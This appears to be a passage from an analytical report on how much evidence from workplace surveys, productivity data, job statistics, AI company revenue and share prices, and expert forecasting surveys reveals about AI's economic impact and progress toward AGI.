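Most of the gains so far are in single tasks. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports a Gallup poll from November 2026 in which frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how they worked with colleagues. Suppose an insurance assessor now drafts reports in half the time, but a manager still signs them off once a week. Customers won't get their money any sooner unless the company changes the sign-off, and it may have good reasons to keep it. Few companies have made such changes. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* (2026) reports that in organisations that had adopted AI, only about one employee in ten strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

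People also have to learn what the tools are good for, and employers don't always help. In PwC's survey, 72% of senior executives but only 51% of non-managers felt they had the resources they needed to learn.

Scientists use AI unusually heavily, so their experience shows what happens once learning to use it is well under way. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

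If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI helps its staff come up with 15 instead of ten, the backlog grows by five a month and the number of tested hypotheses doesn't change. The laboratory may still gain by picking the best ten of the 15 to test, but that gain is smaller than the rise in ideas. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Their figure for time saved needs some caution, because Google sells AI and METR's first trial showed how badly users can misjudge their own speed.

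In medicine the later stages take years. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On 9 September 2026 the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage of testing before approval (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Doctors have to wait to see how the drug affects patients' lungs, and a better model for designing molecules doesn't shorten that wait. So a drug that counts as progress in capability today can't affect many patients' health before about 2030, and its success or failure will reflect the AI of several years earlier.

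### Productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In American businesses outside farming, it grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but by 2.1% over the year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

AI may not explain the extra 0.7 points, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT came out and productivity growth hasn't risen along with the use of AI. More businesses used AI in 2025 than in 2024, but productivity growth fell from 3.2% to 2.3%, according to the government's revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

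That isn't strong evidence against an effect either, because an effect of plausible size would be hard to see. Suppose that the 30% of American employees who use AI at least a few times a week each get 5% more done, and that they are otherwise average workers. National productivity would then be 1.5% higher. If that gain built up over three years, it would add half a point a year to productivity growth, which fell by almost twice that much between 2024 and 2025. The government also revises its statistics after publication. It first estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%.

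AI can also raise measured productivity before it saves anyone time, because building data centres adds to output whether or not the models inside them are useful. US productivity grew at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, and The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) attributed the rise to a boom in AI spending.

Executives can see their own firms more clearly than national figures allow, and most reported no effect from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports a survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 89% said AI had not affected their productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. The average productivity gain was 0.29%. If the 89% gained nothing, the other 11% must have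 averaged about 2.6%. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, although 60% expected none at their own firm.

In *High hopes*, Klement (2026) called the survey a Rorschach test. An optimist sees rising use and better tools and expects the gains to follow, while a sceptic notes that the easiest gains should have come first. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026, so they mostly cover a period when using AI at work meant using a chatbot. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it, so they may not be the first to notice what it can do.

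### Missing jobs

White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes these figures from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which study the labour market. The report's researchers estimate that if white-collar employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend, there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, instead of 31.9 million. They attribute the gap of 1.5 million to people firms never hired, rather than to layoffs.

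A gap like this is the difference between actual employment and the level someone assumed it would reach. Here it is 4.5% of the projected total, and it opened up over roughly seven years. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly than projected after 2019 anyway, for example because of slower population growth or more work moving abroad, no jobs would be missing. If it would have grown 0.3 points more slowly, the estimate of missing jobs would fall by nearly half.

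Even if the size of the gap is right, it doesn't show the cause. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible reasons. The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the early part of the fall. According to Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), the main white-collar sectors have been losing jobs since late 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and at the start of 2024 only 4.6% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services. AI could well have caused some of the more recent losses, but the trend line doesn't distinguish those from the rest.

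One way to do better is to compare jobs that use AI heavily with jobs that don't. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, did this for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using logs of conversations with Claude to see where people actually used AI. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in heavy-use occupations − change in other occupations

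The comparison cancels out anything that affects all occupations equally, such as a general slowdown. The study found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the heavy-use occupations after 2023. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths, which is doubtful because higher interest rates probably hit technology firms harder than hospitals. It is also odd that the effect was largest for the worst-paid workers and absent for the best-paid, since Gallup found that people who use AI at work are more likely to hold good jobs already. The researchers work for Apollo, an investment firm.

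The evidence on young workers conflicts. IBTimes UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs* reports that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen 16% since late 2022. But *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, describes a study of 155 million job postings in which the entry-level share rose to 12.6% in 2025, higher than in any of the previous eight years except during the post-pandemic boom. The results conflict partly because the second study covers the whole economy and measures a share of postings, which can rise while the number of postings falls. In industries that use AI widely, the Burning Glass researchers found that the entry-level share was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed elsewhere.

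That contrast is better evidence for an AI effect than the missing 1.5 million because it includes a comparison group, but it isn't conclusive. McKinsey notes that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York think remote work explains much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because it makes beginners harder to train. Companies' own explanations aren't conclusive either. When Barclays announced about 5,000 job cuts in October, its chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake", according to Observer's *Barclays’ A.I. Bet Signals a New Era for Corporate Hiring* (2026). The director of Yale's Budget Lab, which has found little sign of disruption across the economy, suspects that some bosses blame AI for cuts caused by tariffs or interest rates.

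Call centres are a narrower but more telling case, because chatbots clearly can answer customers' questions. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the Philippines, however, contact centres and other outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association, quoted in The Straits Times (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). Companies may be moving calls to cheaper countries while also automating them.

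### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect most of these results. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and the spread of those products through the economy, known as diffusion. They argue that diffusion sets the pace of economic change, because people, organisations and laws change slowly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity was, which transformed factories but took decades to do so. Owners at first put electric motors where the steam engines had been, and the large gains came only after they rearranged the whole factory around the production line. Safety rules slow diffusion further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if capability rises quickly.

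But unlike electric motors, which couldn't help redesign factories, AI may be able to do some of the work of its own adoption. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that fitting a chatbot into a company takes a lot of tedious work, but an AI that could join as a remote colleague would need much less of it, so AI's economic value might rise suddenly.

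How much AI could speed up its own adoption depends on what is causing the delay. Suppose a hospital needs two years to adopt a new system, with one year to connect software and train staff and another for negotiations, legal review and safety checks. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the whole process takes a little over 13 months. That is a large gain, but it is limited by the steps that AI doesn't speed up. Amdahl's law describes this limit, which also applies to AI research.

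A second reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could have enormous effects before it is widely adopted. AI companies can use their own agents without persuading cautious customers, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has already contributed to a rough doubling in the pace of progress there. These companies employ such a small share of the workforce that their productivity could double without visibly changing any national statistic. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that hospitals and insurers will adopt AI slowly, but that isn't reassuring if the main worry is what very capable models might do rather than how soon they raise GDP.

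If AI begins to spread before firms reorganise, the first signs should appear in work that companies already outsource, such as freelance projects and call centres, because a client can change suppliers without redesigning anything. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. The 5.3% fall in call centres over nearly three years is small, but most of it happened before agents of that quality were on sale.

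## What do revenue, spending and share prices tell investors?

Surveys count an accountant who keeps three agents running all day as one user, but the accountant's employer pays for all three agents. Revenue therefore rises with the amount of AI people use, which adoption rates don't measure. Outsiders had to rely on leaks and company announcements for revenue figures until October 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts to sell shares to the public.

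### What the figures measure

Annualised revenue, also called the run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives the formula that Anthropic uses:

annualised revenue = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

The formula gave about $81 billion on 31 October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier. If the whole rise came from usage fees, customers spent only about $770 million more over 28 days, which the formula scaled up to $10 billion.

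OpenAI also calculates its run rate by combining subscriptions with a projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. But OpenAI wouldn't explain its calculation to Forlini (2026), who notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that a run rate can be based on a quarter, a month or even a single day.

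Reported revenue is what a company actually earned in a period under standard accounting rules. Auditors check the annual figures in a share filing, but Anthropic's third-quarter figures are unaudited. The choice of period makes an enormous difference for a company growing this fast:

| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| 12 months to 30 September 2026 | about $35 billion |
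| Third quarter of 2026, times four | about $68 billion |
| Annualised revenue, 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion |
| Annualised revenue, 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion |

Profit depends even more than revenue on how it is defined. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion. About $72.4 billion of this was largely an accounting adjustment, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. Some investors hold debt that they can convert into shares, so when the company becomes more valuable, its obligations to them grow on paper. The loss from running the business was $693 million. Anthropic made a profit of $1.6 billion on an adjusted measure that leaves out some further costs, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

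Capital spending is money for assets that last for years, such as chips and data centres. Cloud companies do much of this spending and rent the capacity to AI developers, who report long-term commitments to pay for it in their accounts. The spending and the commitments both reflect what executives expect customers to want later. A share price depends on the profits that investors expect will eventually reach shareholders.

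The latest figures for the two companies are:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion (press reports) |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion (31 October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Computing commitments | $901 billion, about half of it before the end of 2030 | about $750 billion by the end of the decade |
| Valuation | about $1.66 trillion (4 December) | $1.25 trillion (latest funding round) |

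### Revenue as a benchmark

Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that AI revenue has removed the good reason cautious people once had for dismissing forecasts of human-level AI as speculation. He thinks plausible extrapolations of this revenue are arguably the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share of the economy within a decade. These extrapolations need fewer assumptions than METR's time horizons, which may not carry over to messier work. He thinks it makes sense to criticise valuations as hype, but less sense to criticise spending that way when it comes from people who use AI every day and can see whether it helps.

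Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year.

Anthropic's filing contains some good evidence that customers find the product useful. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much in total, even counting any who had left. People who buy because of hype don't usually increase their spending that much. Some of the increase may come from a higher cost per task, though, since Anthropic says its agents use more computing power than its other products.

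The acceleration in Todd's figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the combined revenue of two companies can accelerate even if neither company's growth rate rises. He notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, then to 222.5 and 1,429, so it grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

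In the spring Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing as fast or slow to OpenAI's rate. By the third quarter the two companies were growing at about the same rate. According to a German market report, *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose 47% on the previous quarter, after rising 144% in the second, and OpenAI's rose about 49%. Either rate, sustained for a year, would mean growth of a little under fivefold, close to the combined rate for 2025.

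Growth then seems to have slowed further. OpenAI's annualised revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier. One analyst put Anthropic's at nearly $90 billion by late November, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. If that is right, the companies' combined figure rose from about $121 billion to $140 billion in two months, a rate of about 2.4 times a year. Two months is a short period, and a popular model could reverse the slowdown. But Anthropic's revenue growth fell by two-thirds between the second and third quarters, in a year when METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before.

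### Where extrapolation leads

Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that past growth is weak evidence about future growth unless we can explain what causes it and whether that cause will last. A car that kept accelerating at its present rate would eventually pass the speed of light, but nobody predicts this, because we know what limits cars.

The same thing happens with Anthropic. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4,585 million in 2025, a factor of 112 in two years, or about 10.6 a year. If that continued, revenue would be

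- $48 billion in 2026
- $513 billion in 2027
- $5.4 trillion in 2028
- $57 trillion in 2029
- $606 trillion in 2030

Extrapolating Anthropic's revenue soon gives an absurd result, even at the third quarter's slower pace of 4.6 times a year. Starting from $81 billion in October 2026, its revenue would pass the world's annual output, about $111 trillion, by October 2031.

Revenue growth has to slow, but Schubert's conclusion could still hold if it slows a lot. Suppose "a large share of the economy" means a tenth of today's world output. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualised revenue of about $131 billion. To reach that share in ten years, their revenue would need to grow about 85-fold, or 56% a year.

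Another commenter, JoshYou, quoted a rule of thumb based on data from the investment firm ICONIQ. Among fast-growing software companies with revenue above $50 million, each doubling of revenue tends to cut the growth rate by a third to a half. If the two companies follow this rule from the third quarter's pace, their combined revenue in ten years would be between about $6 trillion and $24 trillion. From the slower pace of October and November, it would be about $2 trillion to $6 trillion. Whether AI is projected to become a large share of the economy therefore depends on which few months we start from. The rule is also based on much smaller companies, and it doesn't answer Bouchard's question about causes.

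Bouchard also pointed out that a narrow tool, such as a very good coding assistant, might earn hundreds of billions of dollars without being able to run a company or do original research, so high revenue alone can't show that human-level AI is close. JoshYou agreed that Anthropic's growth doesn't prove this but found it strongly suggestive. He thought the growth already shows that language models will be bigger than the internet or smartphones, barring a catastrophe or a worldwide ban. That was a bold conclusion, since both sides expected the growth to slow.

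A sceptic in the debate offered to bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would stay below $125 billion until the end of 2026. That figure came from simple extrapolation. Annualised revenue had grown about 300-fold in three years, to the $30 billion that Anthropic announced in April (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*). That is about 6.7-fold a year, and nine more months at this rate would multiply revenue by 6.7^0.75, or about 4.2, bringing it to about $125 billion.

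The sceptic will almost certainly be right, because Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 24% a month to get from $81 billion at the end of October to $125 billion at the end of December. It grew 14% in October, and two more months at that rate would bring it to about $105 billion. But investors had been too pessimistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reported that they had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, which Anthropic passed before the end of October.

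The same sceptic also offered to bet against $200 billion by 1 June 2027. That bet is much closer, because seven more months of 14% growth would give $203 billion.

### Why revenue and capability can diverge

When a company cuts its prices, revenue can fall even though customers get more done. If the price of a task halves and customers buy 50% more tasks, revenue drops by a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices on some of their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

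Computing shortages also hold revenue down, because a better model can't bring in much more money without hardware to run it on. Todd didn't expect Anthropic to keep growing at its early 2026 rate of 81 times a year, because there weren't enough chips to serve that many customers. The price of renting chips normally falls by about 30% a year, but it had just risen by 30% in four months. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed. In the third quarter, Anthropic took a $5 billion charge because it had to buy computing hardware at a premium.

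Unreleased models bring in no money from customers, so Anthropic's sales at the time did not reflect any gains in the three unreleased models that METR assessed.

Even when a company sells a model, most of the model's value may go to its users. Todd estimates that Anthropic's agents can do a coding task for $0.30 that would take a person an hour and cost $30. If the agent's work is just as good, the customer saves $29.70, and Anthropic's revenue is 1% of the task's $30 value. Todd thinks competition from open models usually keeps prices below what AI is worth to customers.

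Revenue can also rise without any improvement in the models. ChatGPT's advertising business, which began in 2026, already has annualised revenue of $3 billion. Growth may also come from companies catching up with what older models could do.

A single company's revenue also depends heavily on its rivals. Several early testers of GPT-6.2 said they disliked it, and Forlini reports that one did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. A new Google model was also gaining market share. So OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November is partly evidence that its rivals' models were good.

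Revenue is harder to interpret when AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue. At the time of its public offering, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares to the chip and cloud companies AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These arrangements mostly inflate the suppliers' sales. Anthropic's revenue comes from its customers, although some of those may be start-ups spending investors' money.

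### Can revenue pay for the spending?

The technology writer Ed Zitron made the sceptics' best-known calculation in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (2025). He estimated that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla would spend about $560 billion on AI infrastructure in 2024 and 2025 and earn around $35 billion in AI revenue.

The comparison is a little unfair because chips and buildings last longer than two years. But even spread over five years, the $560 billion comes to $112 billion a year, more than three times the revenue. Revenue has grown a lot since then, and Anthropic alone took in about $35 billion in the 12 months to September 2026. But spending has also grown and is approaching $1 trillion.

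The filing allows a similar calculation for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Of that, $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, including about $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. The other $381 billion falls due over the last 39 months of that period, an average of about $117 billion a year.

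In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio while spending $117 billion a year on computing, it would need annual revenue of about $199 billion. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion. To reach that level by October 2028, annualised revenue would have to grow by about 57% a year, far less than its current pace. Anthropic could therefore withstand a large slowdown in growth but not a stall, because some of its contracts require it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

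OpenAI has less financial slack. It has committed to spending $750 billion by the end of the decade, an average of roughly $180 billion a year, which is more than three times its annualised revenue. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate the money would last just under three years, but the commitments suggest its costs will rise. It is also struggling to raise money. Bloomberg reports that it first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and now wants $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

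Much of the industry's spending also depends on borrowed money. By late October, worry about this debt had caused a worldwide sell-off in AI and technology shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Investors had begun to doubt that the trillions going into data centres and chips would pay off quickly enough to justify share prices, and higher borrowing costs made them more cautious.

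There can be an AI bubble even if AI progress is fast. A bubble exists if investors have paid more for AI companies than future profits will justify, whether or not the technology works. Many shareholders lost nearly everything in the dot-com crash of 2000, but internet use kept growing.

### The market fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it more than 10% below its 6 October record. Seven of the largest technology companies lost over $1 trillion in market value that day, according to Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*. Investors blamed the fall on election results, but the index had risen 1.44% the day before, after the same results.

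Investors had worried about financing for longer. The Korea Times reports that concerns about "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips, had grown since American interest rates rose in late summer. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November.

Higher interest rates reduce the value of distant profits directly. An investor who wants a return of 5% a year will pay $61 today for $100 of profit in ten years:

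100 / 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 61

At 6% the same profit is worth $56, about 9% less. Shares in AI companies are particularly sensitive to changes in the rate because most of the profits investors hope for are many years away.

The sell-off resumed on 4 December, when the Nasdaq fell 2.4% to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Investors had just learned that OpenAI was nearly 20% behind its internal revenue target. Nvidia, the biggest maker of AI chips, fell nearly 8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly accounts. The day before, senators had questioned its chief executive about the suspected diversion of its chips. The Business Times' *Nasdaq slides as Nvidia, OpenAI fuel fresh AI jitters on Wall Street* adds that investors were worried about rising costs and political opposition to data centres. Of investors'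 concerns, only OpenAI's disappointing model had much to do with the technology, and even that may have had more to do with competition.

Anthropic's shares fell that morning too, but closed up 4.1% at a record $126. The company had sold them for $83 on 18 November, and they traded as low as $73.85 on 25 November. The price rose about 70% in the nine days after that low, which can't reflect an equal improvement in the company's models. Expectations had already moved sharply in October, when some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances, Khaleej Times reports.

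The shares even rose on news that would slow progress. On 30 November Anthropic confirmed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares gained 15.9%. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), another German market report, lists other possible reasons for the gain, including rumours of strong November revenue and the shares' addition to indexes that many funds follow.

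Share prices are more useful as evidence of what investors expect. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the third quarter's pace for three more years, it would reach about $8 trillion a year. If investors then valued the company at only one year's revenue, and wanted a return of 25% a year until then, it would be worth about $4 trillion to them today. They value it at about $1.66 trillion, so they must expect growth to slow considerably or see a high risk that something will go wrong.

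## How much can surveys of experts tell us?

Survey researchers can ask people directly what they expect AI to do and when, whereas share prices mix investors' views of AI with interest rates, politics and the fortunes of individual companies. But survey answers depend a great deal on who replies and how the question is worded. Over the past two years, most groups of experts have also underestimated progress in AI capabilities.

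### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of researchers who had published machine-learning papers. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. For the first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts contacted 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, and 21% replied.

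The newest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The table gives the year by which each group of respondents saw a 50% chance of two milestones.

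| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016, surveyed experts expected the first milestone to be 45 years away. By the end of 2024 they expected it to be 18 years away, so the expected wait had fallen by 27 years in only eight. Before the latest results came out, *The case for AGI by 2030* correctly predicted that the experts' forecast dates would move earlier again. If an outsider can tell in advance which way experts will revise their forecasts, the experts are probably revising them too slowly.

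These dates depend partly on statistical choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers before combining the curves. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40. The date for a 50% chance then has to come from the fitted curve. If the chance is the same every year, that date is about 124 years away, but a curve that flattens out might never reach 50%.

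The Forecasting Research Institute set up the other main survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a series of monthly surveys. The Institute goes back to the same panel, so it can see whether individuals have changed their minds, whereas each AI Impacts survey reaches a different set of people. The experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The Institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

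Wave 8, in April and May 2026, included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median forecast for when this would happen, if it does, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

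LEAP's experts gave a date eight years later than AI Impacts' 2042. This is odd, because LEAP's system doesn't have to do any physical work and its panel answered more than a year after the AI Impacts survey. Some of the difference may come from the economists and policy researchers on LEAP's panel. The requirement that most of one's colleagues agree could also add a few years.

### Every task or every job?

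If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Yet respondents in December 2024 put the date for every job 56 years after the date for every task. That gap is nearly three times as long as the 19 years the date for tasks has moved since 2016.

Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap between the two milestones, at least if respondents answered the question as written. AI Impacts told them to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Even a specialist review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), wrongly describes the later milestone as also requiring economic deployment.

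*The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that respondents hadn't thought very carefully. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because AI Impacts first asked about four particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. It is easier to doubt that a machine will replace a surgeon than to doubt a general statement about tasks. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. A journalist could use the same survey to report either 2042 or 2098 as the year when researchers expect machines to surpass people.

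LEAP's best-known result had a different problem, which was that its wording didn't match the question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported the average answers as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress.

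The 23% shows that experts expected "rapid" to be a minority view in 2030, but not how likely they thought rapid progress was. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and nearly everyone else "moderate" would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that the panel as a whole will call progress rapid. Another expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does would give the same answer. The Institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

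One of those critics, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), also cited a 2023 survey by the Institute in which different wording changed people's estimates 750,000-fold. That survey predates LEAP and asked about existential risk (human extinction or something comparable), not the speed of AI progress. Estimates can differ that much only if some are below about one in 750,000. For example, 5% is 750,000 times one in 15 million, and few people have any feel for probabilities that small. The 56-year gap in AI Impacts' survey is a better guide to how much wording matters for forecasts of AI.

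### Present abilities, future abilities and social effects

Surveys often combine questions about what AI can do now, what it will be able to do in the future, and how it will change society. Someone can be good at answering one of these and bad at the others.

Experts have both overestimated and underestimated what existing AI systems can do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid for, a surprisingly high figure four years before ChatGPT. *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that in 2023 researchers didn't expect AI to do simple Python programming until 2025, although it could probably do so already.

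Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. In it, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, but 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. They were all looking at the same public models, so much of this disagreement must be about what counts as AGI or what those models can do, rather than about how fast they are improving.

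In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) asked young mathematicians about their own circumstances, which people should know most about. But people can misjudge even these. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on their own working time by 40 percentage points on average.

Forecasting AI's economic effects requires knowledge of both the economy and AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and colleagues put the same questions to economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Swedroe reports in *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* that 61% of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts' median forecast for economic growth was an ordinary 2.5% a year. Klement adds in *How fast is AI going to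 develop?* that the experts expected moderate progress to raise growth by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Even assuming rapid progress, only AI industry staff expected growth above 4%.

LEAP's experts gave similar answers in Wave 10, in June and July 2026. They expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also reports that they expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. They expected hardly any change in life satisfaction. So economists who forecast modest growth aren't necessarily sceptical about AI's capabilities. Many expect capable AI but think something else will hold the economy back.

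### Who counts as an expert?

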